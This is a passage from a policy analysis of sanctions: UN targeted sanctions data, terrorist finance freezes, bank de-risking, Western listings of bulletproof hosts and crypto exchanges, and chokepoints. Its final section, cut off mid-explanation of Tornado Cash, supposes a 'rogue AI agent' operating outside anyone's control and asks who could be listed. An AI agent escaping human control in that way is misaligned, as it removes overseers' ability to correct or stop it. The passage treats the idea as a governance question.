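For each aim in each episode, the researchers judged the outcome on a scale from 1 to 5 and the UN sanctions' contribution to it on a scale from 0 to 5. A contribution score of 0 means that the sanctions made matters worse, 3 means that they reinforced other measures, and 5 means that they were the most important single factor. The researchers called an episode effective if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3.

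| Aim | What an outcome of 4 requires | Effective, 2012 results | Effective, later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | The target meets most of the Council's objectives | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | The target's costs rise and it makes minor changes of strategy | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | The Council states the norm and others strongly stigmatise the target | 43% | 27% |

Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that UN targeted sanctions were rated effective 22 per cent of the time across all three aims in the final dataset, compared with 31 per cent in 2012.

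The sanctions on Libya were among the few that succeeded in coercing their target. In April 1999 the Libyan government handed over two men suspected of bombing Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, for trial before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. It later paid compensation and renounced terrorism. The researchers scored the outcome 4 instead of 5 because Libya had not met the exact terms of the original resolutions.

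Six months after that handover, the Council made a similar demand of the Taliban and failed. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's work suggests some reasons. They consider targets with a strong ideological or religious commitment almost impossible to coerce. Sanctions also have more effect on a target that trades heavily with the countries imposing them, and Libya sold oil to Europe while the Taliban had little trade to lose. The Council had promised Libya that it would suspend the sanctions once the suspects arrived, but it made the Taliban a comparable promise, so such an incentive is clearly not enough by itself.

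The Consortium's example of effective constraint is Liberia between May and December 2003. The Council banned Liberian timber exports, which helped pay for President Charles Taylor's wars, and Taylor went into exile that August. But rebels had already come within ten kilometres of his capital, and an international court had indicted him for war crimes. The loss of timber money probably hurt him, but it is unclear how long he could have held out against the advancing rebels if he had kept it.

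### What the percentages cannot show

The problem seen in Liberia affects the whole dataset. In all 56 episodes studied by 2012, governments used other measures alongside UN sanctions. Negotiations accompanied sanctions in more than 90 per cent of episodes, peacekeepers in 59 per cent and military force in 55 per cent. The contribution score is meant to separate the effect of sanctions from everything else, which the researchers called the hardest part of their analysis. They acknowledged that such databases rest on thousands of "semi-subjective judgments".

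These judgements can change the results considerably. In 2012 the researchers counted 22 episodes as effective in constraining and 24 as effective in signalling. The later figure of 27 per cent of 63 episodes is only 17. Adding seven episodes cannot reduce the number of successes, so the team must have rescored several of the old ones or divided them up differently. There may have been good reasons for this, but the success rate for constraint fell by about a third without any corresponding change in the world.

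The numbers are also small. The published percentages suggest that the Council was trying to coerce someone in 47 episodes. Six of these were successes, which gives the 13 per cent for coercion in 2012. If the researchers had scored one more as a success, the rate would have been 15 per cent.

Dividing sanctions into episodes can make a slow success appear in the data as a success preceded by failures. The researchers credit Libya's surrender of the suspects to an episode that began on the day of the handover, when the Council suspended its sanctions. They assign the seven years of pressure before that day to earlier episodes.

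The dataset also has no comparison group. Measuring what sanctions add would require similar crises in which the Council did nothing, but the dataset contains only cases where it acted. The Council usually acts when a crisis is already severe, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are. The dataset omits governments that yielded to a threat before any sanctions began, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk think that threats work better than sanctions themselves. Pressure on governments may therefore succeed more than 10 per cent of the time.

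Finally, most of the data concern civil wars. According to Eckert, one of the study's leaders, counter-terrorism was the main objective in 14 per cent of episodes, or about nine of the 63, and these include Libya. The researchers judged effectiveness as of 1 January 2014, according to the Graduate Institute, Geneva's *Targeted Sanctions*. That was six months before ISIL declared its caliphate, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether sanctions constrained ISIL, which has to be judged from the group's finances instead.

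### Sums frozen and the price of an attack

In the first three months after the attacks of September 2001, states froze about $112 million belonging to people and groups on the UN list. UN monitors reported in 2002 that states had frozen only about $10 million more in the next eight months. By mid-2006, the total that states had reported to the Monitoring Team had fallen to about $91 million.

Totals of frozen assets are a poor measure of success. They rise when a listed man happens to be rich and fall when the committee removes him. Some of the money belonged to businessmen such as Kadi, who were later delisted. The totals also leave out money that donors withheld for fear of being listed, and money that reached the group through channels that banks could not detect.

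The attacks themselves were cheap. The 9/11 Commission's staff and the Monitoring Team both published cost estimates in 2004, and the British Home Office published one for the London bombings in 2006.

| Attack | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, 1998 | About $10,000 | 9/11 Commission staff |
| USS *Cole*, Aden, 2000 | Less than $10,000 | Monitoring Team |
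| New York and Washington, 2001 | $400,000–500,000 | 9/11 Commission staff |
| Bali nightclubs, 2002 | About $20,000 | 9/11 Commission staff |
| Istanbul truck bombs, 2003 | Less than $40,000 | Monitoring Team |
| Madrid trains, 2004 | About $10,000 | Monitoring Team |
| London transport, 2005 | Less than £8,000 | Home Office |

These figures are rough. The Monitoring Team thought that the embassy and Bali bombings might have cost up to $50,000 each, and Spanish investigators later estimated about €50,000 for Madrid. Even so, the sum frozen by the end of 2001 would have paid for the September attacks more than 200 times over. No freeze is likely to stop a group from finding £8,000.

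The September 2001 hijackers opened accounts at American banks in their own names and received ordinary transfers from the United Arab Emirates, according to the Commission's staff. None of them was on the UN list. A freeze can only stop people a government has already identified, and nobody had identified these men to their banks as a threat.

Running Al-Qaida cost far more than its attacks did. The staff estimated that before 2001 it spent about $30 million a year, most of it raised from donors in the Gulf and diverted from charities. Between $10 million and $20 million of that went to the Taliban. This is the best argument for targeting Al-Qaida's money, because a shortage might have deprived it of its camps and its hosts' goodwill, even if it could still have afforded attacks.

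The 9/11 Commission's staff criticised the freezes of late 2001, finding that American officials had wanted to name as many people as possible, as quickly as possible, and had sometimes relied on weak evidence, as in the al-Barakaat case. Over the next two years, agencies came to prefer following money to freezing it, because transfers show who is connected to whom, and a freeze alerts the account holder and usually ends the trail. The Commission's final report compared trying to starve terrorists of money to trying to catch one kind of fish "by draining the ocean".

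The commissioners wanted governments to keep tracking terrorist money vigorously. They thought that by 2004 Al-Qaida had less money and found it harder to move, but they attributed this to the death or capture of several important facilitators. That is evidence that removing facilitators constrains a group. It is much weaker evidence that listing them does, because a listed facilitator who is still free may be able to arrange more transfers.

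### How the groups raise and move money now

The Monitoring Team reports to the committee every six months. Its July 2025 report, circulated with the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 July 2025 from the Chair* (2025), described groups changing how they handle money. Insight Monitor (2025), a newsletter on terrorist financing, referred to hawala "in the cloud" in the heading of its review of the report. Hawala is an old way of sending money without a bank. A dealer in one city takes the cash, a partner in another city pays out the same sum, and the two settle their debts later. Dealers who keep their records online have no ledger in the shop for police to seize.

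The next report, issued with the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), highlighted Jama'a Nusrat ul-Islam wa al-Muslimin (JNIM), Al-Qaida's affiliate in Mali and its neighbours. JNIM was blockading fuel deliveries to Mali's capital and had abducted more than twenty foreigners. The Monitoring Team had received reports of a single ransom of around $50 million. If those reports are right, the ransom was about a hundred times what the September 2001 attacks cost, and paying it was illegal because JNIM is on the list and the freeze covers ransoms.

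Other groups take money and property from the people around them. ISIL's West African branch extorts money from villages near Lake Chad. Fighters linked to its Sahel branch collect taxes in north-west Nigeria and steal cattle. The Allied Democratic Forces, an ISIL affiliate in eastern Congo, reportedly convert cryptocurrency over satellite internet, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Innovation at the Margins, but Continuity at the Core* (2026).

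By June 2026 the pattern had changed little. Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, a summary written with Chinese security interests in mind, reports that local extortion and taxation still provided much of the money, while groups made increasing use of cryptocurrency and hawala. It also says that the Monitoring Team recommended adding fields for digital currency to the list and made recommendations about beneficial ownership (who really owns a company). Both concern practical weaknesses in the freeze. An exchange that knows its customers mainly by their wallet addresses gets little use from a list of names and birth dates, and a bank cannot freeze a listed man's company if it does not know that he owns it.

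The list also leaves out many of the people now in charge. In February 2026 the Monitoring Team marked as "not listed" the leader of Al-Qaida's Yemeni branch; Abdul Qadir Mumin, whom some governments believe to be the overall head of ISIL; and Abu Bakr al-Mainuki, a senior ISIL figure in West Africa who was dead by the end of May. Security Council Report (2026) relays a warning that a list which does not reflect the current leadership risks losing its effect. The gap matters more for travel than for money, because a travel ban applies only to a named person, while paying Al-Qaida or ISIL through any of their leaders is already illegal.

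### Whether listing has constrained them

The best case that listing has constrained these groups starts with the ways of raising and moving money that they have lost. In the 1990s Al-Qaida's supporters could raise money openly through charities and move it through ordinary banks. Today a banker who knowingly helps a listed group risks prison, and a wealthy donor risks losing the use of his whole fortune. The group must rely on couriers, who can be robbed or arrested or can keep the cash, and on dealers who charge for the risk. There is some evidence that this hurt Al-Qaida. In a letter of July 2005 that American intelligence released, its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, asked its commander in Iraq for about 100,000 (he named no currency) because many of his sources of funds had been cut off. Al-Qaida in Iraq called the letter a forgery, but if it is genuine, it is the kind of statement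 that the Consortium counts as evidence of constraint.

Supporters of listing also argue that it produces intelligence. A list gives banks a reason to check their customers and report what they find. American officials credited records from SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks, with helping them to find Hambali, who helped organise the Bali bombings. But those records came from subpoenas, which do not need a public list, and investigators learn most from accounts that remain open.

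The opposing case is that these groups hardly depend on anything a freeze can reach. A fighter who collects a toll in cash and spends it on fuel in the next town never deals with a bank. ISIL is the clearest example. At its height it earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year from oil and from taxing the people it ruled, and took several hundred million more from bank vaults in the cities it captured. The UN estimated its reserves at between $50 million and $300 million in early 2019, and between $25 million and $50 million by 2022. ISIL was ruined by the loss of its territory and by air strikes on its oil trade and cash stores. Listing may have made it harder to spend the money abroad, but ISIL was under UN sanctions throughout its rise.

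This argument is stronger because some entries on the list describe men who died years ago, and others give too little detail for a bank to identify the right person. A government that harbours listed people can make them even harder to identify. According to Chu Hai College, the Monitoring Team reported in 2026 that leaders of Al-Qaida's South Asian branch in Kabul had received Afghan national identity cards. A genuine card in a new name would get a listed man past most banks' checks.

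Listing seems to constrain a group when its money has to cross a border or pass through a business that checks its customers. It does much less against a group that collects and spends its money in the same place. Al-Qaida before 2001 depended on distant donors, which made it fairly vulnerable. JNIM is vulnerable only when someone abroad pays a ransom, and then the payer often has a strong reason to break the rules.

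### Lawful customers whom banks drop

A bank that handles money for a listed person may face a large fine and bad publicity. It earns very little from a small money transfer company or a charity working in Somalia, and checking every payment would cost more than the customer brings in. Many banks therefore close the accounts of all customers of this kind, even those that have done nothing wrong, a practice known as de-risking.

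In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the company that had taken over much of al-Barakaat's trade, that it would close its account. Barclays said it was worried about weak controls across the money transfer business, and did not accuse Dahabshiil of funding terrorism. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order, and the two sides settled the following year. In February 2015 a small Californian bank that handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia also closed its Somali accounts. Somalis abroad were then sending home more than a billion dollars a year, much of it for food, rent and school fees.

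Charities have the same difficulty. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network found that two thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with banks. Most of them complained of delayed transfers, higher fees or unusual requests for documents. Only about 6 per cent had lost an account, but delays can also do harm, for example when the money is for winter tents.

The 1267 list is only one reason banks close accounts. They also fear penalties under money-laundering law and national sanctions. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to the American authorities, chiefly over Mexican drug money and dealings with countries such as Iran, and other banks became more cautious as a result. Nobody knows how many accounts would have stayed open if the UN had listed no one.

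De-risking also works against the purpose of the list. Some Somali companies that lost their accounts began flying banknotes to Dubai, which made it harder for investigators to learn who was paying whom. The Consortium found a similar effect more widely. In 2012 it recorded increased corruption or crime as a side effect in 62 per cent of episodes, and humanitarian harm in 39 per cent. These figures cover every kind of targeted sanction, including bans on timber and flights, so they do not measure the harm from freezing individuals' assets alone.

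### Why 27 per cent is not a score for listing individuals

The Consortium found that sanctions worked 10 per cent of the time when the aim was to coerce and 27 per cent of the time when it was to constrain. These figures don't show whether listing individuals works better than pressing governments, because the Council has pursued each aim against every kind of target. The 10 per cent includes attempts to coerce rebels and terrorist groups, and the 27 per cent includes efforts to weaken governments, such as Taylor's. Most episodes count towards both figures, because the Council usually wanted to coerce and constrain the same target at the same time.

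The two rates also measure achievements of very different value. A target counts as coerced if it does most of what the Council asked, but it counts as constrained if it only faces higher costs and makes minor changes of strategy. If the Taliban had surrendered bin Laden, the Council would have got what it wanted. If listing his financiers had made his money 20 per cent more expensive to move, that might also have counted as a success, but he would still have been in Afghanistan planning attacks. A one-in-ten chance of coercing a target may well be worth more than a one-in-four chance of constraining it.

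In 2012 the study's researchers found that coercion failed more often against rebels and terrorist groups than against government leaders. It worked better when the demand was narrow, such as handing over suspects. Sanctions on one country for helping a sanctioned party in another were rare but appeared "highly effective". This suggests that pressing a haven government is more promising than the 10 per cent figure implies, provided that the government has something to lose and is not committed to the fugitive's cause, whereas the Taliban had little to lose and were committed.

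When a group will not give in to any threat, constraining it makes more sense than coercing it, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk recommend constraint for Al-Qaida. This reasoning does not show that listing Al-Qaida's suppliers works better than pressing the governments that shelter it.

A researcher could test that more directly, because the Consortium's codebook records whether each episode was aimed at a government, a terrorist group or the facilitators of a banned activity. But there are only about nine counter-terrorism episodes to divide among these three types of target, so the answer would depend on two or three cases.

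## Listing the companies that provide hosting and payments

The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union have tested sanctions on suppliers more directly than the Security Council has. They acted against cryptocurrency exchanges first, and since February 2025 they have also listed several companies that rent servers to criminals and to hackers working for Russia. The effect of listing a hosting company is easier to check than the effect of most sanctions, because anyone with the right sensors can see whether the company's network is still running a week later.

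### What a bulletproof host needs

Bulletproof hosting means renting out servers with a promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. If a victim reports a fake bank website, an ordinary host switches it off, while a bulletproof host leaves it running or moves it to another address. Customers include drug sellers, thieves of personal data, and ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Because many criminals share a host, action against one company could disrupt hundreds or thousands of them at once, according to the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*.

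Some hosts are less open about what they do, answering some complaints and ignoring others so that they can still present themselves as lawful businesses. *One Step Ahead* (2025), a study by the American security company Recorded Future, includes them under the broader term "threat activity enablers".

Whatever it promises its customers, a host has suppliers of its own. It needs:

- a data centre, which provides space, power and cooling (many hosts rent racks in someone else's building);
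- carriers, the larger networks that connect it to the rest of the internet;
- internet addresses, the numbers by which other computers reach its servers;
- a way to collect its customers' money and pay its own bills.

Many of these suppliers are in Western Europe, even when the host is Russian. For example, Recorded Future (2025) described how the German carrier aurologic connects directly to large data centres in Langen, near Frankfurt, and in Amsterdam. RIPE NCC, the membership body that registers internet addresses for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, is also based in Amsterdam.

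The US government can forbid American firms to deal with a company in St Petersburg, even though it cannot close the company's office. Once the company is listed, American firms must block any of its property they hold and report it. The ban also covers any company in which listed parties together own half or more. Three men each owned 33 per cent of Aeza, a Russian hosting company. The Treasury listed all three, so any other company they owned in the same shares would also be blocked.

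In the EU, the assets freeze bars data centres from renting racks to a listed host. RIPE NCC must also obey EU sanctions, so it freezes a listed member's registration, which prevents the member from transferring its IP addresses or obtaining more. The member can still stay online, because carriers decide whose traffic to carry.

Network suppliers sometimes cut off only part of a listed party's audience. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) reports a May 2023 test of the website of Gazprombank, a Russian bank on a US sanctions list. The companies that protected the site from floods of junk traffic seemed to be blocking visitors from countries that had imposed sanctions, for reasons the researchers did not know. If sanctions were the reason, they cut off foreign visitors but left the site open to Russians.

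### Zservers

On 11 February 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia listed Zservers, a Russian hosting company that had leased IP addresses to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit. The US also listed two Zservers administrators, according to Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025). The UK listed six employees and XHOST, a British front company. SecurityWeek reported that customers could pay Zservers anonymously in cryptocurrency. The company had servers in the United States, Russia, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Finland, according to ForkLog (2025).

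The next day Amsterdam police raided a data centre and seized 127 of these servers, which took them offline. The police had been investigating for more than a year, according to the statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*, so the listing did not prompt the investigation, although the governments may well have coordinated the timing. The listing also did not oblige the data centre to cut Zservers off under Dutch law, because the EU had not listed the company.

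Data centres in the United States did have to stop serving Zservers. There seems to be no public count of the servers it lost there or the customers it kept, so the only measured effect, the loss of 127 servers, came from police action. Russia, Zservers' own country, was the hardest place to reach. Speaking for the State Department in *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*, Bruce (2025) accused Russia of continuing to offer cybercriminals "safe harbor".

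### Stark Industries

Researchers have followed Stark Industries Solutions much more closely. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, registered it in Britain two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It was largely a brand name for their hosting company, PQ.Hosting. According to Recorded Future, Stark soon became a central platform for a pro-Russian group that overwhelms websites with traffic, and the criminal gang FIN7 also used it.

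The EU listed Stark and both brothers on 20 May 2025 through the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/965* (2025). In the same round of measures, it widened its listing criteria to cover people who facilitate Russia's destabilising actions, according to Mayer Brown's *EU & UK Adopt New Sanctions Targeting Russia* (2025). By then Stark had moved part of its network.

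| Date | Event | Time from the listing |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2025 | Stark transfers a block of its Russian addresses to a new Russian company, UFO Hosting | 37 days before |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reports that the EU plans to list the brothers | 12 days before |
| 13 May | A new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, registers with RIPE NCC | 7 days before |
| 20 May | The EU lists Stark and the brothers | |
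| 29 May | PQ.Hosting renames itself THE.Hosting, under the Dutch company WorkTitans | 9 days after |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own network identity | 35 days after |
| 18 May 2026 | Dutch investigators arrest two men and seize more than 800 servers | Almost a year after |

The leak gave the brothers twelve days to prepare. *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), an article on the journalist Brian Krebs's site KrebsOnSecurity, emphasizes this. But the April transfers came more than three weeks before the leak, so the brothers either had an earlier warning or moved those addresses for another reason.

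By August 2025 Recorded Future had judged the listing "largely ineffective". Measurements in GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* support this. GreyNoise, which runs sensors that record hostile traffic, saw activity on the old network peak between 18 August and 15 September, about three months after the listing, then shift to WorkTitans by November. Both companies sell data on hostile networks, so they have a commercial reason to stress that the threat persists, but address registrations are public and other researchers can check them.

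KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the EU also listed PQ.Hosting, but Recorded Future, which reproduced the identifying details from the EU's entries, found only Stark and the brothers. Recorded Future thought that omitting the parent company might have been a critical gap. The gap was probably smaller in law than in practice, because EU firms must normally also freeze the assets of a company that a listed person owns. But WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment agency, which made the connection harder to see.

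A listing can later lead to a criminal investigation of people suspected of supplying the listed parties, as it has in the Netherlands. The Dutch investigation rests on the country's Sanctions Act of 1977, according to Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026), and the suspected offence is making economic resources available to listed parties. One suspect allegedly ran the new Dutch company. The other ran a firm, identified by reporters as MIRhosting, that allegedly connected it to the internet. MIRhosting's founder told KrebsOnSecurity that the transfer was not meant to evade sanctions and that the hardware and customers had gone to WorkTitans before the listing. The address records show that addresses were transferred to WorkTitans from 29 May, but not when the hardware was sold, so they do not settle whether the founder's account is true.

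Customers whose servers were among the 800 learned that their data was permanently lost. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* (2026) reports that about 20 addresses on the network attacked the company's sensors on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after, which was the network's normal rate. These counts show that the network was still running, but they are small and come from only one company's sensors, so they cannot show how much of the hosting business the raid destroyed.

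MIRhosting might have been the place to stop WorkTitans. KrebsOnSecurity reported that WorkTitans reached the wider internet only through this carrier, which the EU had not listed. MIRhosting denied wrongdoing and said it had suspended service to WorkTitans, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026). Yet ELLIO found WorkTitans' addresses still in use eight days after the raid. The suspension may have been incomplete, or WorkTitans may have found another carrier. When WorkTitans registered its network in June 2025, it named ten networks it intended to exchange traffic with.

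### Aeza and Media Land

On 1 July 2025 the United States listed Aeza Group, a St Petersburg hosting company with three equal owners. Its customers had included the BianLian ransomware group, operators of password-stealing programs, and BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market. The United States also listed Aeza's British branch, in coordination with the UK's National Crime Agency. Russian police had already arrested two of the owners over BlackSprut, but the third kept the company running. So even a government that shelters hackers may act when they sell drugs to its own citizens.

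Silent Push, another security company, saw some of Aeza's addresses begin moving to a network belonging to Hypercore, a British company, on 20 July, nineteen days after the listing. Four months later, in November, the Treasury listed Hypercore too, describing it as a company that Aeza had registered to move its infrastructure and evade sanctions, according to The Dallas Express. It also listed Aeza's new director.

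Stark, XHOST, Aeza's branch and Hypercore were all registered in Britain, which gave the UK government some influence over each of them. But registering a company there is quick and cheap, and none of them was hard to replace.

The November 2025 measures also covered Media Land, another St Petersburg host, which the US, the UK and Australia listed together with its owner, Alexander Volosovik. Journalists had identified him in 2019 as the man behind a well-known hosting service for criminals. The United States listed more of the business than it had with Zservers, including an employee who collected customers' payments, a woman who handled Volosovik's finances, and three subsidiaries. The name of one subsidiary, Data Center Kirishi, suggests that Media Land owns a data centre in Russia, which would reduce its need to rent space in Amsterdam.

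The EU listed Volosovik, Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud on 13 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets Russian-linked cyber attackers, asset freezes coordinated with UK*. In its reasons for listing Volosovik, the Council of the European Union said his company had helped cybercriminals since 2016. The EU listing came almost eight months after the American one and extended the ban to European carriers and data centres. It was part of a package of nine people and four entities, the first that the EU and the UK adopted in parallel under their cyber sanctions, according to *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), a page from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

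No one appears to have published a before-and-after measurement for Media Land like those for Stark. The EU listed the company in July, which suggests that officials did not think the American measures had put it out of business, but this is weak evidence because governments also list defunct companies.

### Exchanges and frozen stablecoins

Ordinary banks usually freeze the accounts of listed customers, so criminals often use cryptocurrency exchanges that make few checks on their customers. Garantex, registered in Estonia and run mainly from Moscow, was one of the largest of these exchanges. The United States listed it in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three more years. According to American prosecutors, it kept changing its wallets so that other exchanges would not recognise its payments, and it had handled at least $96 billion in transactions since 2019.

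It stopped on 6 March 2025, when American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web addresses and servers, and Tether froze about $28 million in its wallets. Tether issues the most widely used stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a constant value, in this case one dollar. The company can block any wallet that holds its tokens, which stops the owner from moving them, whereas nobody can freeze a bitcoin. Tether is based in El Salvador but keeps most of its reserves in US government debt, which gives it good reason to cooperate with Washington. In December 2023 it adopted a policy of freezing wallets that the US Treasury had listed.

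According to the Treasury, Garantex's staff set up an exchange in Kyrgyzstan called Grinex, where customers recovered their balances in A7A5, a token tied to the rouble. A Kyrgyz company issues A7A5, and a Russian state bank holds the deposits behind it, so the issuer has no reserves in New York to protect. The Treasury listed Grinex in August 2025, five months after Garantex closed, and said the exchange had already handled billions of dollars.

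The seizures and Tether's freeze came on the same day, so their roles in stopping Garantex are impossible to separate. It is clearer that the 2022 listing had not stopped it. Dutch investigators had already used seizures in September 2024, when they took the servers of two other exchanges, PM2BTC and Cryptex, and €7 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Seizure of 7 million euros of crypto currency* (2024), a notice from FIOD, the Dutch financial crime agency.

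In October 2025 the US Treasury barred American banks from keeping correspondent accounts that serve Huione Group, a Cambodian payments business, rather than freezing the group's assets. The Treasury found that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. A correspondent account is one that a bank keeps at another bank to make payments in a foreign currency. Without access to one in New York, directly or through a partner, a bank can hardly pay anyone in dollars.

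By that time Telegram, the messaging service, had closed Huione's online marketplace, where merchants sold money laundering services and stolen data to scammers. It did so in May 2025, shortly after the Treasury proposed its measure and after Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had reported on the marketplace. Many merchants moved to Tudou, a rival marketplace on Telegram that Huione partly owned. By late June, Elliptic found that Tudou was taking in about as much as Huione's marketplace had. Telegram could have closed Tudou too, but did not do so in those weeks.

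North Korean programmers who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names, and send their wages to the state, depend on a more scattered set of helpers. People abroad lend them identities, receive their work laptops and convert their pay. On 12 March 2026 the Treasury listed six people and two companies for such help. One was a Vietnamese businessman who, the Treasury said, had turned about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans. The Treasury estimated that the workers had earned almost $800 million in 2024, so even if he converted the whole sum in a single year, he handled only about 0.3 per cent of a year's income.

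Sanctions were useful there because the United States could not simply arrest a man in Vietnam. It prosecutes helpers at home. In July 2025 a court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for keeping dozens of laptops in her house so that North Koreans could appear to be working from America. When the United States lists or jails a helper, the workers look for a replacement, and a great many people have the bank account and spare room they need.

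### Foreign banks and secondary sanctions

Ordinary sanctions bind the listing state's own people and firms. Secondary sanctions also threaten third parties abroad with penalties for doing business with a listed party. A Turkish bank breaks no Turkish law by taking a listed Russian's money, but it may lose its dollar accounts in New York.

On 22 December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Within weeks, several banks in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates responded by closing Russian accounts or holding up payments. In February 2024 Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many Chinese exporters used for trade with Russia, told customers that it would stop handling that trade. Larger Chinese banks began asking for more documents and returning payments.

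The order reduced exports to Russia. Turkish exports there fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier. Chinese exports fell by almost 16 per cent in the year to March, the first fall since mid-2022. The Treasury did not penalise a foreign bank under the order until January 2025, when it listed Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan. The threat of penalties had been enough for most banks, because their business in dollars was worth far more to them than their business with Russia.

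The pressure then weakened as traders found other ways to pay. Small Chinese banks with little dollar business took over some of the payments, and intermediaries handled others for a fee of several per cent. The sharp fall in Chinese exports to Russia lasted months rather than years, and over 2024 as a whole they rose by about 4 per cent. The threat may still have worked in part, since Russia was paying more for its imports and waiting longer for them, and exports might have grown faster without it.

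The banks also refused lawful business, much as they had with Somali money transfer companies. They returned payments from Russian importers of consumer goods, although nobody had listed the importers and the goods had no military use.

### Chokepoints

These cases have such different results largely because some suppliers are much harder to replace than others. A chokepoint here means a supplier that is both hard to replace and exposed to the state imposing the sanctions. The target can switch from an easily replaced supplier with a few days' work, and a supplier with no customers, assets or staff within the state's reach can ignore the threat of sanctions. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman popularised a similar idea in 2019, writing about hubs of the world economy that a state can close to its enemies.

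| Target | What it relied on | Hard to replace? | Exposed to the state that acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers | Data centres in five countries | No | Some of them |
| Stark Industries | Dutch data centres and carriers | No | Yes |
| Aeza | British companies and foreign carriers | No | In part |
| Media Land | Apparently its own data centre in Russia | Probably | No |
| Garantex | Tether's tokens | Yes, for dollar balances | Yes |
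| Huione's marketplace | Telegram | Fairly | In part |
| North Korean remote workers | Helpers in many countries | No | Only some of them |
| Russian importers | Foreign banks with dollar accounts | Yes, for several months | Yes |

Tether and the dollar-clearing banks are the only suppliers here that clearly meet both conditions. The banks are the cleaner test, because the payments stopped without any police seizure. Their case also suggests where to apply pressure, since Washington only had to frighten the few hundred banks through which all the Russian importers paid, rather than find every importer.

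None of the hosting companies' suppliers was a chokepoint. Europe has many data centres and carriers, and a new company can sign with one before any government has heard of it. A listing applies to a name, so a host can escape it by changing its name faster than governments can list the new one. Stark took nine days to reopen as THE.Hosting, and the first known penalty for anyone involved came almost a year later. Better secrecy would have helped, as would listing the parent company and the known carriers on the same day, but neither would have stopped a host with a new owner on paper from buying connectivity elsewhere.

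Some of the harm to a listed host does not show up in network measurements. If it changes its name, it may still lose customers who fear a raid, pay more to carriers that know what it is, and have its money refused by banks. Stark arguably met the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's low standard for being constrained, but it was still serving attackers the following year. De Volkskrant, a Dutch newspaper, found that WorkTitans and MIRhosting were the networks pro-Russian attackers used most against Danish public bodies in the week of Denmark's local elections in November 2025. MIRhosting said it had found no sign of this in its traffic.

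Seizures took far more servers offline than listings did, and police do not always need a listing to make them. *Dutch police takes down bulletproof hosting hub linked to 80+ cybercrime cases* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Dutch police seized 250 servers in November 2025 from a host that had appeared in more than 80 investigations, and it mentions no sanctions. In the Stark case, the EU listing gave investigators a simpler offence to prove. They need to show only that a Dutch landlord supplied a listed party, and probably that he knew or had reason to suspect who it was, not that he took part in his tenants' attacks. A listing may therefore be more useful as a basis for later prosecutions than as a way to cut off a host by itself. It can serve that purpose only where the police want to prosecute, as they did in Amsterdam but not in St Petersburg in these cases.

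Using a chokepoint also encourages people to find ways around it. Tether's freeze gave Russian traders a reason to hold a token Tether does not issue, and threats against large banks sent business to small ones. The EU has extended its sanctions as money has moved to new platforms. In July 2026 it listed four more parties connected with A7, the payment network behind the rouble token, and extended its transaction ban to 14 cryptocurrency platforms in Georgia, Panama, the United Arab Emirates, the Marshall Islands, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus, according to EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*. It also gave itself the power to ban dealings with cryptocurrency providers across a whole country, to deter governments from letting such platforms operate from their territory.

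## Who would be listed if the actor were a rogue AI agent

Every company in those cases had an owner or a director whom a government could name. On 8 August 2022 the United States listed Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its core has no owner or director and consists of programs that nobody can change or switch off. A rogue AI agent would also be software outside anyone's control, so this listing is the closest precedent for putting an agent on a sanctions list.

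### A mixer that nobody runs

Anyone can read every payment on Ethereum, a ledger shared by thousands of computers. Tornado Cash is a program that hides the link between a payment's source and its destination. A user pays a fixed sum, say 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later he proves to the program that he holds a valid code, without showing which deposit it belongs to, and the program sends 100 ether to a new address. An observer can guess the link if his was the only deposit, but if a thousand people have paid in, the withdrawal could belong to any of them.

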